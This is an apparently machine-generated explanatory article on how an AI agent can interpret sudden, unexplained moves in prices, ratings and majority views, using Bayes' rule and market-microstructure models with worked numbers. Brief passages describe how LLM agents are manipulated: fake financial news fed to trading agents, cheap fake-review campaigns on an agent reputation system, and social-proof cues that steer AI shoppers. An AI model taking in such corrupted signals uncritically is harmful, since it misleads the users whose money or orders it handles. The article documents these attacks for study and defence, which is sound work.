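# How an AI agent should interpret sudden unexplained shifts in signals from other agents

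## What could a sudden shift mean, and what must the agent decide?

A shared signal is a quantity that many agents can both see and influence, such as the price of a share, the star rating of a seller or the majority view of a group. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs. They consult shared signals because one easily read number can summarize what thousands of others have seen, bought or concluded. Economists call the true worth underlying a share's price its fundamental value. By extension, the term can also mean the true quality of a seller's goods or the right answer to a group's question.

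When a shared signal moves abruptly and nobody has announced a reason, its readers have to work out why. Fundamental value may have changed, and others may have noticed first, or the signal may have moved for reasons unrelated to value. Economists have studied this problem for decades. Language-model agents now face it too. These are programs in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) chooses and carries out actions such as placing an order or picking a supplier.

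### Prices, ratings and majority views

Many exchanges form prices through an order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that have not yet been matched. *Limit Order Books* (2010) gives the usual definitions. The bid price is the highest price among the waiting buy orders, the ask price is the lowest among the waiting sell orders, and the mid price is the average of the two. Suppose the bid for a share is $99.98 and the ask is $100.02, so the mid price is $100. If every buyer offering more than $97 withdraws and one at $97 remains, the mid price falls to $98.51 even though nobody has sold anything. The price of the last trade stays the same, so an agent needs to know whether its data feed supplies the mid price or the last trade price.

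In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price can be read as the event's probability. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that a contract that pays $1 if the event occurs and trades at $0.60 suggests a 60% chance. This reading applies to liquid markets, where people can trade without moving the price much. In a thin market, one impatient buyer could raise the apparent probability by ten percentage points.

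In the simulated marketplace of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), AI buyers choose products partly by the seller's rating, then give each purchase a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so existing ratings affect which sellers receive new ones. The buyers are instructed to rate honestly for the sake of other buyers. Online shops usually display an average rating, which changes more easily when a seller has few ratings. If a seller has 20 ratings averaging 4.6, six one-star reviews lower the average to about 3.8. A seller with 2,000 ratings and the same average would need around 570 one-star reviews to fall that far.

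A majority view is the least precise of these signals, because often nobody counts it properly. If six of seven research assistants judge a document authentic, a newcomer learns a good deal, provided the six examined the document and didn't just copy each other. Sellers also use claims about majority views to promote products. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added sentences such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" to one of two matched products and raised its price until an AI shopper chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the cues they tested each won at least 95% of choices, but the premium needed to cancel a cue's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. In such cases, the AI shopper sees a seller's report of what others chose and can't check it.

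### Where AI agents already use them

In 2026, retail investors gained easy ways to connect AI agents to financial markets. On 27 May, the American brokerage Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own agents to a separate trading account, at first for shares only. In late September it began offering ready-made agents, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers had by then opened more than 150,000 accounts under the earlier scheme, and that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase opened its accounts to customers' agents in June, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts* (2026). Charles Schwab has been more cautious. Its October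 trial began with a single AI model and gave it no power to move client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

Some of the agents Robinhood suggests to its customers rely on assumptions about what signals mean. One buys "oversold" stocks and sells them once they return to their average, which assumes that a sharp fall is an overreaction. Another buys a "5-star rated" dog toy for no more than $30, treating the rating as reliable.

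In purchasing, *Flowr* (2026) describes a design for supermarket chains in which an agent compares suppliers on quality history, delivery reliability and price, then drafts orders for a person to approve. Experiments give some idea of how heavily such agents weigh ratings. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents built on 17 models choose between two similar products. For 14 of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by roughly 30 to 80 percentage points. For people choosing between the same pairs, the effect was 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers note that customer ratings often track objective quality poorly.

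Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured products with higher ratings and more reviews. But when one of eight otherwise identical products was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 still picked a different one about 15% of the time. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, and neither experiment tested a rating that had just changed.

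### Four explanations for a jump

A sudden shift may mean that other agents are acting on private information, which is relevant facts that some agents have and others lack. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, describes how such information spreads in a market. A trader who thinks the price is above the asset's value sells. The others see the price move, try to infer what the seller knew, revise their own estimates and trade in turn. Product reviews spread private information in a similar but cruder way, because reviewers describe a product that the next buyer has not yet tried.

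Others may also have acted for reasons unrelated to value. In the Congressional Research Service's example of hedging, an airline buys fuel contracts to fix its costs. Its purchases can push the price up even if it knows nothing new about fuel. A fund whose clients want their money back has to sell holdings, whatever it thinks of them. Buyers may give a seller one star because the courier lost the parcel. Movement that carries no information about fundamental value is noise. Informed traders benefit when noise is hard to tell apart from their own trades. Galanis notes that in the classic market models of Kyle (1985) and of Glosten and Milgrom (1985), noise traders provide camouflage for those who know more.

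The agents may also be copying one another, with or without good reason, which economists call herding. Copying explains the size of a shift better than its origin, because some agent had to move first, and that first move may have been well informed, accidental or dishonest. Roberts describes retail trading agents conferring and moving together into or out of an asset, but as a hypothetical, not as something observed on Robinhood.

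Finally, someone may be manipulating a shared signal to mislead those who read it, or the signal may be faulty. One example of manipulation comes from ERC-8004, a public system, recorded on blockchains, in which clients leave feedback about AI agents for other agents to consult. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its records up to May 2026 and found that a single entry could move an agent's overall score, and that the median cost of building or destroying a reputation was under six cents. It flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as coordinated fakes, depending on the blockchain.

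A signal can also be corrupted on its way to the agent that reads it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys language-model trading agents, some of which handle real money, and describes an attack that fed them invented financial news. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. Ordinary faults can also corrupt a signal. If a platform loses a month of five-star reviews, the average rating drops much as it would after a campaign of one-star reviews.

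These causes can occur together. A few fake reviews can lead honest people to copy them, and in a flash crash (a very fast, large price fall that mostly reverses soon after), forced selling and imitation can reinforce each other. Still, it helps to consider the explanations separately at first, so that the agent can judge how probable each one is.

### Weighing the explanations with Bayes' rule

Suppose a purchasing agent buys parts from an outside supplier. Overnight, the supplier's rating falls from 4.6 to 3.8 without explanation. Every number in this example is invented.

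Before looking at the rating, the agent gives any day a prior probability of 1% for a real quality failure, 0.5% for an attack with fake reviews, 0.5% for a platform fault and 98% for an ordinary day. It also estimates how often each cause would produce a drop like this one. For a quality failure it uses 0.3, since many failures would show up in reviews slowly or only slightly. For a review attack it uses 0.6, because an attacker wants a sharp drop, and for a platform fault 0.5. On an ordinary day, the chance of such a drop is negligible.

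Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines the two sets of numbers:

P(explanation | drop) = P(drop | explanation) × P(explanation) ÷ P(drop)

The vertical bar means "given". The agent multiplies each explanation's prior by the chance of the drop under that explanation, then divides each product by their sum, here 0.0085, to get the posterior chances.

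| Explanation | Prior chance | Chance of such a drop | Product | Posterior chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real quality failure | 1% | 0.3 | 0.0030 | 35% |
| Review attack | 0.5% | 0.6 | 0.0030 | 35% |
| Platform fault | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 29% |
| Ordinary day | 98% | negligible | negligible | negligible |

The chance of a quality failure has risen overnight from 1% to 35%, but the supplier's goods are still more likely than not to be as good as they were.

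These figures are easier to follow using a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Before the drop, a quality failure was twice as probable as an attack, so the prior odds were 2 to 1. The drop is half as probable under a failure as under an attack (0.3 against 0.6), so the likelihood ratio is one half and the posterior odds are even.

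The same drop has a likelihood ratio of about 54 in favour of failure when the alternative is everything other than a quality failure, including ordinary days. The ratio is high because the drop is strong evidence that something unusual has happened. When the agent compares failure only with an attack, the drop slightly favours an attack. An agent that considers only "failure" and "nothing unusual" will conclude that the supplier has almost certainly failed, because it has left out the other explanations.

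The answer also depends on numbers that are hard to know. If drops of this size happened on one ordinary day in a thousand, the posterior probability of an ordinary day would be about 10%, and that of a quality failure would fall to 32%. The prior for an attack matters more. Raising it from 0.5% to 5% would lower the probability of a quality failure to about 8% and raise that of an attack to 85%. The share of fake reviewers that Xiong and colleagues found is not a daily probability of attack, but it leaves an agent reading ERC-8004 scores little justification for a prior as low as 0.5%.

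The example also leaves out copying and unrelated grievances, such as a courier strike. Adding either explanation would require a prior for it and an estimate of how often it produces such a drop, and would lower the posterior probabilities of the other three.

### From belief to action

Bayes' rule gives the agent a probability, here 35%, but doesn't determine what it should do. That also depends on how much harm a bad batch or a delay would do, which varies from order to order. At the same 35%, the agent might sensibly let an order of printer paper go through but hold an order of brake hoses. It could also buy a smaller quantity, ask the supplier, or pass the decision to a person.

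The decision also determines which explanations the agent needs to tell apart. For tonight's order, it doesn't need to distinguish a review attack from a platform fault, because in both cases the parts are as good as before. The two explanations have a combined probability of 65%. The difference matters when the agent decides whether to trust the platform's other ratings tomorrow, because a fault may have affected every supplier on the site, while an attack may have affected only one.

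Confusing belief with action does the most damage when the agent keeps notes. Ren and colleagues describe a fictional case in which a trading agent reads an altered headline on day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5, and nobody reviews this until a loss appears on day 9. A purchasing agent makes a similar mistake if it holds the brake hose order and records "supplier unreliable", even if holding the order was right. If it instead records a 35% chance of a quality failure, with the date and the drop that prompted the estimate, it can still revise the figure when the platform or the supplier explains the drop.

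## How much does a price move reveal about what others know?

In the supplier example, the agent weighed separate explanations for a falling rating, but several causes usually move a market price at once, because it responds to the sum of everyone's orders, informed or not. The agent therefore needs to know how much of a move reflects information. Economists can answer this exactly for an idealized market, using a noisy rational expectations model. In this model, traders correctly infer what they can about others' private information from a price that is also affected by noise.

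### What outsiders can recover from a price

The best-known version is in Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Their market has a safe asset and a risky one, and the risky asset's payoff is θ + ε. Any trader can pay a fixed cost to learn θ in advance, but nobody can learn ε. Traders who pay are informed, and the rest see only the price. The supply of the risky asset varies at random, and uninformed traders can't observe it. This is the noise in the model, and it works much as if some holders had to sell for cash.

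An informed trader buys more when θ is further above the price, P, and less when more uncertainty remains. Leaving out interest on the safe asset, each informed trader's demand is:

(θ − P) ÷ (aσ²)

Here a measures how strongly traders dislike risk, and σ² is the variance of ε, a measure of how widely it spreads around its average. The price settles where demand equals supply. If f is the fraction of traders who are informed and x is the supply per trader, then:

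f × (θ − P) ÷ (aσ²) + (1 − f) × (demand of one uninformed trader) = x

An uninformed trader sees the price and knows how much traders in the same position buy at that price. Only θ and x remain unknown. Rearranging the equation gives a single number that combines them:

w = θ − (aσ² ÷ f) × (x − x̄)

In this formula, w is the combined signal and x̄ is the average supply. A high w may mean that θ is high or that supply is low, and the uninformed trader can't tell which. Grossman and Stiglitz prove that the price rises linearly with w, so the trader learns exactly as much from the price as from w.

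The factor aσ² ÷ f determines how much supply obscures θ. It grows when informed traders are fewer or more cautious, because they then trade less on what they know. If a and σ² are both 1 and half the traders are informed, the factor is 2. If supply has a variance of 1, the noise in w then has a variance of 2² × 1 = 4.

### From a surprise to an estimate

Suppose θ also has a variance of 4, and w turns out 6 higher than expected. Because the model's random quantities all follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the best estimate of θ moves by a fixed share of the surprise:

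change in estimate = surprise × variance of θ ÷ (variance of θ + variance of noise)

When both variances are 4, the share is one half, so the agent raises its estimate by 3. Suppose the noise variance is instead 12, because the variance of supply has tripled. The share falls to a quarter, and the agent should raise its estimate by only 1.5. An agent that still assumes a noise variance of 4 raises its estimate by twice as much as it should.

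| True noise variance | Correct share | Correct move after a surprise of 6 | Average squared error with the correct share | Average squared error with the other row's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |

The last column gives the average squared error over many such surprises. An agent that ignored the price would have an error of 4, the variance of θ. An agent that uses one half when a quarter is right therefore gains nothing from the price, and it also believes its error is only 2. Assuming too much noise does less harm here, raising the error from 2 to 2.5.

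The surprise of 6 is a change in w. With these numbers and a noise variance of 4, it raises the price by 5.25. The uninformed agent raises its estimate by only 3, so it considers the asset too expensive after the rise and sells. Pálvölgyi and Venter (2015), in *Multiple Equilibria in Noisy Rational Expectations Economies*, confirm that throughout the standard model, uninformed traders expect a lower return when the price is higher, which means they expect part of a jump to reverse.

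If everyone knew that the noise variance was 12, the same surprise would raise the price by 5.1. The two price moves are almost the same size, yet one justifies a revision of 3 and the other a revision of 1.5. An agent can't work out the right revision from the size of the move alone.

### Why some noise has to remain

Grossman and Stiglitz show that a market without noise, where the price fully reflects what informed traders know, could not last if information costs anything. If supply never varied, w would equal θ, and every trader could read θ from the price. Each informed trader could then stop paying for information and do just as well, so they would all stop. But once nobody paid, the price would contain no information, and it would be worthwhile for someone to buy information again. Neither situation is stable, so the market has no equilibrium.

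The argument holds only if information costs less than the first buyer gains from it, which with the numbers above means less than about 0.8, in the same units as the payoff. An agent can expect a price in a working market to reflect only part of what others know, because nobody would have had a reason to buy information that the price fully revealed.

More noise also leads more traders to buy information. In the example, exactly half the traders become informed when information costs about 0.55. If the variance of supply triples and everyone knows it, trading on information becomes more profitable, and more traders buy it until about 87% are informed. The noise variance in w is then back to 4, and the right share is back to one half. Grossman and Stiglitz call this exact offset "remarkable", and they prove it only for their particular assumptions about risk and probability. The offset also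 depends on traders having adjusted, so an agent that meets the extra noise before anyone has responded faces a noise variance of 12.

Another of their results is that when prices reveal nearly everything, traders hold nearly the same beliefs and have little reason to trade. Low trading volume is therefore weak evidence that a price is uninformative, although a single large order can still move the price a long way in a thin market.

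### How an insider hides in the noise

The informed traders in this model take the price as given. A large trader knows that its own orders will move the price, and plans accordingly. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, studied a single insider who knows exactly what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random alongside the insider. Market makers, the dealers who set the price and take the other side of each trade, see only the total of all orders. They set the price at their best estimate of value given that total:

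p = p₀ + λy, where λ = σᵥ ÷ (2σᵤ)

Here p₀ is the price before trading, y is net buying in shares, σᵥ is the standard deviation of the asset's value, and σᵤ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. The price impact, λ, is how much one extra share of net buying raises the price. It is high when the insider could know a lot and noise traders trade little.

Suppose the value variance is still 4, so that σᵥ is 2, and σᵤ is 1,000 shares. Then λ is 0.001, and net buying of 1,000 shares raises the price by 1. The insider's most profitable order is 500 shares for every unit by which the value exceeds the price. If the asset is worth 3 more than its price, the insider buys 1,500 shares. If the noise traders' orders cancel out, the price rises by 1.5, half of the gap. If noise traders sell 1,500 shares, the price doesn't move, although the insider knows it is 3 too low. And if noise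 traders buy 1,500 shares when the insider has no reason to trade, the price still rises by 1.5.

Buying more would raise the price the insider pays, while buying less would forgo profit. The insider does best when its orders are exactly as variable as the noise traders' orders. Market makers therefore attribute half of any unexpected net buying to information. This is the previous example's calculation in another form, because dividing net buying by 500 gives the gap between value and price plus noise with a variance of 4. Net buying of 3,000 shares corresponds to a surprise of 6 and raises the price by 3.

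The insider's profits depend on how much noise hides its orders. If noise traders' typical orders double in size and everyone knows it, the insider doubles its orders too and λ halves. The price still absorbs half of the private information, but the insider's profits double at the noise traders' expense. Kyle adds that this result would not hold if the insider disliked risk. It also requires everyone to know σᵤ. If the variance of the noise orders tripled without the insider or the market makers noticing, the noise variance in the calculation would be 12, and prices would respond to order flow twice as strongly as they should.

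In Kyle's model, an insider without rivals spreads its orders over many rounds of trading, which produces many small price moves. In the limit of continuous trading, the price moves without jumps and reflects all the private information by the close. A sudden jump would therefore need another cause, such as informed traders racing one another.

### When hedging is mistaken for bad news

On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by more than 20% without any news that seemed to justify it. People suspected portfolio insurance, a trading rule that limits an investor's losses by selling shares as prices fall and buying them back as prices rise. Because the rule dictates these sales, they carry no information about what the shares are worth. But insured portfolios made up only about 2–3% of the market, and traditional models could not explain how so little selling caused such a large fall.

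In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, Gennotte and Leland (1990) offered an explanation by adding such hedging to a noisy rational expectations model. Some traders each hold a different signal about value, as in Hellwig (1980). Others know something about supply and can recognize some sales as unrelated to value. When nobody recognizes the hedging, traders see the price fall and suspect that others have received bad news. They lower their own estimates and buy less, so the price falls further, and the rule requires hedgers to sell again.

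A simple calculation shows how the feedback builds up. Suppose that every fall of 1 makes hedgers sell enough to push the price down by a further amount g, which in turn triggers more sales. If g is below 1, the total fall is:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

Hedging doubles the original shock when g is 0.5 and multiplies it by five when g is 0.8. If other traders mistake the hedging for informed selling, each hedging sale moves the price further. This raises g even though hedgers sell no more shares than before.

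A crash requires g to vary with the price. Hedging rules of this kind sell fastest within a certain price range. Suppose g is above 1 between prices of 95 and 80, and below 1 everywhere else. As selling pressure builds, the price slides from 100 to 95 in small steps. At 95, one more small sale removes the last stable price in that region, and the price jumps to the next one, somewhere below 80, even though that sale was no larger than the ones before it. The price may not recover when the additional selling stops, because over some range of supply the market can balance at either a high or a low price, and it has now settled at the low one.

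The size of the drop depends heavily on who knows about the hedging. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* (Jacobs, 1997) reports Gennotte and Leland's calculations for a market in which hedgers hold 5%. The market can fall by 30% when nobody else knows of their plans, but falls by 1% when everyone does. Even a fairly small group of traders who recognize the sales as hedging can do much to steady the price, because they buy without fearing that the sellers know something they don't.

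Gennotte and Leland therefore recommended that hedgers announce their trades in advance, a practice called sunshine trading. Hedgers have no secret to protect, so in principle they lose little by announcing. Jacobs notes the objection that other traders might sell ahead of an announced sale and make the fall worse, but also cites a model by Admati and Pfleiderer (1991) in which announcements attract speculators who supply liquidity when hedgers need it.

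The 30% figure comes from a model that assumes about twice as much hedging as there was in 1987. Gennotte and Leland also compare a market before and after a small change, without following traders through time. Traders who saw the drop at 95 coming would start selling earlier, which might make the fall more gradual. However, the market stayed low after the crash. This fits a lasting shift in estimates better than a brief shortage of buyers, which should have reversed quickly.

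Hedging can amplify price moves even when traders know about it. In *Amplification and asymmetry in crashes and frenzies*, Ozsoylev (2007) analysed a simplified version in which every trader knows the hedging rule and hedging is too weak to produce a jump. News and sales made to raise cash still moved the price further than they would have without hedgers. Falls were also larger than rises if hedgers sold faster at lower prices. Ozsoylev cites Hong and Stein (2003), who found that nine of the ten largest one-day moves in the S&P 500 share index since 1947 were falls.

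Like portfolio insurers, investors who trade with borrowed money may have to sell as prices fall. *Leverage, forced asset sales and market stability* lists banks and private investors among them. In Britain and the United States, a private investor can borrow half the cost of a shareholding. A 10% fall in the share price then wipes out 20% of the investor's own money, and the lender may demand cash or sell the shares.

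If bad news leads to forced sales, supply depends on θ, which violates the variance calculation's assumption that the two are independent. In the running example, forced sales that doubled the effect of bad news on w would lower the right share from 0.5 to 0.4. A combined signal 6 below expectations would then justify cutting the estimate by 2.4 instead of 3.

### When nobody can see the orders

In Gennotte and Leland's account, traders misjudge why others are selling. *Market opacity and fragility* (Cespa and Vives, 2025) shows that a market can break down even when nobody has private information about value and nobody trades at random. The model has two rounds of trading. In each round, a new group of investors has an unplanned holding of a risky asset and trades to reduce its exposure. Dealers who dislike risk take the other side. The outcome depends crucially on how well the investors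 in round two can see the orders left over from round one.

If investors can see a surplus of sell orders, they know the price is low because of hedging and can profit by buying. Their buying leaves the dealers with less to absorb and steadies the price. If the orders are hidden, the same investors may sell into a surplus they don't know about. Trading at that price becomes riskier, so investors absorb fewer of one another's orders and the dealers have to absorb almost all of them. High trading costs normally discourage trading, but in the opaque market the investors who face the highest costs can be the ones who trade most intensely, so illiquidity leads to more illiquidity.

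The market may then have several equilibria, some liquid and some not, and a modest shock can move it from one to another. Cespa and Vives give the example of a cyberattack that removes a few of the dealers who are always present. The market can recover once the shock passes, which produces the pattern of a flash crash. This requires a good deal of opacity, dealers who can bear little risk, and an asset whose payoff is very uncertain.

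In this model, the price can move sharply even when everyone acts rationally and no one has learned anything new about fundamental value. The variance calculation treats the amount of noise as fixed, but here it depends on how many dealers are active and how much traders can see, both of which can change within minutes. An agent interpreting a price move can therefore use the number of visible orders as evidence, along with any sign that its own data feed is delayed or incomplete.

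### The standard model can also jump

The price can jump even in the basic model, without hedgers or hidden orders. Economists had long solved that model by assuming that the price is a linear function of w and checking that this worked, so it seemed that the price would always be linear in w. Pálvölgyi and Venter proved that the linear solution is the only one in which the price varies continuously with θ and supply. They also constructed solutions with jumps and showed that Hellwig's model has them too.

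In the earlier formula, w = θ − 2(x − x̄), w can be 3 below its expected level because θ is 1 above average and supply is 2 above average, or because θ is 4 below average and supply is half a unit below. In the familiar solution, both cases produce the same price, so the uninformed can't separate them. In a solution with jumps, they can produce clearly different prices, and someone who knows which prices go with which case can tell a shortage of buyers from real bad news.

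In these solutions, a small change in price can justify a large change in belief because it moves the price from one region to another. Uninformed traders may buy more at a higher price, and a rise may point to further rises. The familiar model predicts the opposite in each case. Pálvölgyi and Venter could make the price reveal almost exactly what the informed traders know by dividing the possibilities finely enough. That brings back Grossman and Stiglitz's puzzle about why anyone would pay for information they could infer from the price.

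It is an open question whether any real market behaves this way. Traders would all have to agree on which prices belong to which case, and the proof doesn't explain how they would do so. Still, the result weakens a common justification for using a fixed share such as one half, because even an agent that knew every variance in the model exactly would also have to know which solution the other traders were following.

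### Where the estimate of noise comes from

Most of these difficulties arise because the agent has to know how much noise there is. Grossman and Stiglitz assume that uninformed traders have learned this from long experience, by watching many prices together with the payoffs that followed. Similarly, an agent with good records can compare past surprises with later payoffs and calculate how much of a typical surprise proved justified, without measuring the two variances separately. In the running example, 100 past episodes would give a share of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.06, which is precise enough to rule out a share of 0.25.

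But the records describe past conditions, and a sudden unexplained move is itself a reason to doubt that those conditions still hold. A large fund may be selling everything it owns, or dealers may have withdrawn from the market. If the noise variance tripled this morning, all 100 episodes will still give an estimate of one half, and the agent will confidently make the mistake shown in the table. The calculation also assumes that noise is accidental, but someone who moves a price on purpose can choose the moment when others trust it most.

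Outside financial markets, the agent may not have usable records. A prediction market contract pays out on a known date, so the agent can check earlier prices against results. A supplier's rating has no such date, and a group's majority view may never be tested. The same formula applies to these signals in principle, but the agent often has to guess the noise variance.

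## Should a larger jump be believed more or less?

When an agent knows how noisy a price is, it should revise its estimate in proportion to the size of the surprise. This rule fails when the agent doesn't know whether the other traders have private information or are acting on a rumour they wrongly trust. The right revision can then grow more slowly than the jump, and sometimes the agent should revise least after the largest jumps.

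### When the others may know nothing

*Signal or noise?* (Banerjee and Green, 2015) models this problem as a market. An asset pays its average amount plus a random part, d, with variance σ². One group of traders receives a signal, S, and trades on it. With probability π they are informed, and S equals d plus an error. Otherwise S equals a random number unrelated to d, plus the same kind of error, but the traders believe in it just as firmly. The agent is in the position of the remaining traders, who are rational and uninformed and don't know whether the first group is informed.

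The uninformed traders can work out S exactly, because the supply is fixed and they see both the price and the quantity that the others buy. S averages zero, so its size is the size of the surprise. They only need to decide whether S is informative.

If the others are informed, the best estimate of d is λS, where λ is the variance of d divided by the variance of S. This λ measures the signal's reliability and has nothing to do with Kyle's price impact. If the signal is worthless, the best estimate of d is zero. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives:

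estimate of d = π × λS + (1 − π) × 0 = πλS

The remaining uncertainty has two parts. Even a trader who knew the others' type would be unsure of d, with a variance of σ²(1 − λ) if they were informed and σ² if they were not. The average of these is σ²(1 − πλ). The agent also doesn't know whether λS or zero is the right estimate. A quantity that equals λS with probability π and zero otherwise has a variance of π(1 − π)λ²S². Adding the two parts gives:

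variance of d = σ²(1 − πλ) + π(1 − π)λ²S²

The last term grows with the square of the surprise, because a bigger S moves the two estimates further apart. Suppose σ² is 1, λ is 0.5 and π is 0.9. A surprise of 1 raises the estimate by 0.45 and leaves a variance of 0.57. A surprise of 5 raises the estimate by 2.25 but leaves a variance of 1.11. The variance was 1 before anyone traded, so the agent is now less sure of the payoff than if it had seen nothing. If π were 0.5, any surprise larger than 2 would have this effect. The last term disappears only when the agent is certain that the others are informed or certain that they are not.

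In this version of the model, the size of S is not evidence about who is trading. Banerjee and Green gave both kinds of signal the same distribution, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 for every S, and π stays at 0.9 however large the surprise. They assumed this to separate the effect of uncertainty about others from the effect of learning about them.

### Why bad news moves the price more

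Traders who dislike risk pay less for an asset when they are less sure of its payoff. A large surprise in either direction makes uninformed traders less sure. After bad news, this uncertainty lowers the price further than the lower estimate of the payoff would alone, while after good news it counteracts the rise from the higher estimate.

Leaving out interest, the price in the model is:

average payoff + (κ + (1 − κ)π)λS − κ × aσ²(1 − λ)Z

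Here a is again the traders' dislike of risk and Z is the supply of the asset. The weight κ is the uninformed traders' variance divided by the sum of their variance and that of the traders with the signal. If π = 0.5, λ = 0.5, σ² = 1 and a × Z = 4, a surprise of 3 in either direction raises κ from 0.60 to 0.72, which increases the discount for risk by 0.25. Changes in the traders' estimates move the price by 1.29 in the direction of the news. Good news therefore raises the price by 1.04, and equally bad news lowers it by 1.54.

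In the example, a rise of 1.04 and a fall of 1.54 reflect surprises of the same size, so an agent that infers news from price changes will overestimate the bad news if it assumes the surprise behind the fall was about 50% larger. The price can even drop as good news gets better, which would happen here between surprises of 2 and 3 if a × Z were above 16. One price could then match two different surprises, which is why the uninformed traders need to see quantities too.

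Some evidence fits this pattern. Banerjee and Green cite Skinner (1994), who found that share prices reacted about twice as strongly to companies' voluntary disclosures of bad news as to those of good news. But other mechanisms can produce the same asymmetry. Veronesi (1999) derived it from investors' uncertainty about whether the economy is in a good or a bad state. In that model, prices overreact to bad news mainly in good times, while in Banerjee and Green's model the asymmetry appears whatever the state of the economy.

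### What later outcomes teach

The agent learns more about the others once the asset has paid. If they were informed, S should lie close to d. If their signal was worthless, S and d should be unrelated. When d and the error both have a variance of 1, the likelihood ratio in favour of informed traders is:

√2 × exp(S²/4 − (S − d)²/2)

Even when a large jump doesn't immediately change the probability that the others were informed, it makes the later outcome a much stronger test of whether they were. Suppose the agent began with π = 0.9 and saw a surprise of 3. If the payoff d is later 2, the probability that the others were informed rises to 99%. If d is 0, it falls to 57%, and if d is −1, it falls to 4%. After a surprise of only 0.5, a payoff of −1 would have lowered the probability only to 81%.

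What an agent learns about today's traders is less reliable if different traders arrive tomorrow. In the dynamic version of the model, the type of trader stays the same between periods with probability q. If q is 0.95, a 99% belief that today's traders are of a given type becomes a 94% belief about tomorrow's, and a 4% belief becomes about 9%. An agent that keeps records of who was right should likewise give older records less weight, at a rate that depends on how quickly the market's participants change.

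Learning about other traders can also make prices more volatile. When uninformed traders are almost sure that others are informed, a payoff far from what they expected makes them less sure, and prices become harder to predict. In one of Banerjee and Green's calculations, a payoff surprise of two standard deviations raised the volatility of the next period's returns from 25% to about 32%. Large price moves can therefore follow one another even when the underlying news arrives independently each period.

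It is less clear whether an agent should expect a jump to reverse. In Banerjee and Green's simulations, returns tended to reverse, with a correlation of about −0.22 between one period and the next. *Trading under uncertainty about other market participants* (Papadimitriou, 2023) analyses a market that contains informed and noise traders at once, in a proportion that others have to learn. In the dynamic version, price moves tend to continue, a pattern called momentum. Both models are built on uncertainty about other traders, so an agent can't predict from that uncertainty alone whether a jump will continue or reverse.

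### When the size of a jump reveals its source

The assumption that both kinds of signal have the same distribution is convenient but often implausible. Suppose that research produces moderate signals and rumours produce wild ones. Informed signals still have a variance of 2, but worthless ones now have a variance of 18, so their typical size is three times as large. Keep π at 0.9 and λ at 0.5. The likelihood ratio in favour of informed traders becomes:

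3 × exp(−2S²/9)

For small surprises the ratio is close to 3, because rumours seldom produce small moves. It falls to 1 at a surprise of about 2.2, and larger surprises count against the others being informed. The agent updates π with the ratio, then multiplies the result by λS.

The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Suppose that informed signals have a variance of 18 and worthless ones a variance of 2, so real news often causes large shifts while rumours cause small ones. Keeping λ at 0.5 then requires a payoff variance of 9. The likelihood ratio becomes ⅓ × exp(2S²/9), which rises with the size of the surprise.

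| Surprise | Same variance: chance informed | Same variance: change in estimate | Wild rumours: chance informed | Wild rumours: change in estimate | Dramatic news: chance informed | Dramatic news: change in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.45 | 96% | 0.48 | 79% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 90% | 1.35 | 79% | 1.18 | 96% | 1.44 |
| 5 | 90% | 2.25 | 9% | 0.24 | 99.9% | 2.50 |

With wild rumours, the estimate peaks at about 1.18 when the surprise is 3.1, then declines. A surprise of 5 should move the agent only half as much as a surprise of 1. With dramatic news, the agent should accept almost all of λS at a surprise of 5 but be more sceptical at 1. The agent starts out 90% sure that the others are informed in all three cases, so the answers differ only because of which explanation produces extreme moves more often.

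With wild rumours, the agent is also most uncertain after a surprise of intermediate size. The variance of d rises from 0.53 after a surprise of 1 to 1.77 after a surprise of 4, where the two explanations are almost equally likely. It falls back to about 1 after a surprise of 7, because the agent has dismissed the signal and returned to its original belief.

Banerjee and Green found something similar when they replaced the believers in worthless signals with traders who know they have no information, and made the supply of the asset random. Large combined signals then pushed the probability of informed trading towards zero or one, which reduced the extra discount for risk. In Papadimitriou's model, by contrast, extreme news makes uninformed traders less certain about both the mix of traders and fundamental value, and the price becomes less informative. An agent therefore can't assume that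 a large enough move will show who caused it.

Past records can help the agent choose between the three cases. Surprises of 5 or more in either direction would occur about twice in 100 episodes with wild rumours, about 21 times with dramatic news and almost never if both signals had a variance of 2. The agent could quickly identify dramatic news by counting these surprises. But it could easily see none in 100 episodes with wild rumours, and it would then have no direct evidence about how to treat the first one.

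### Outliers and heavy tails

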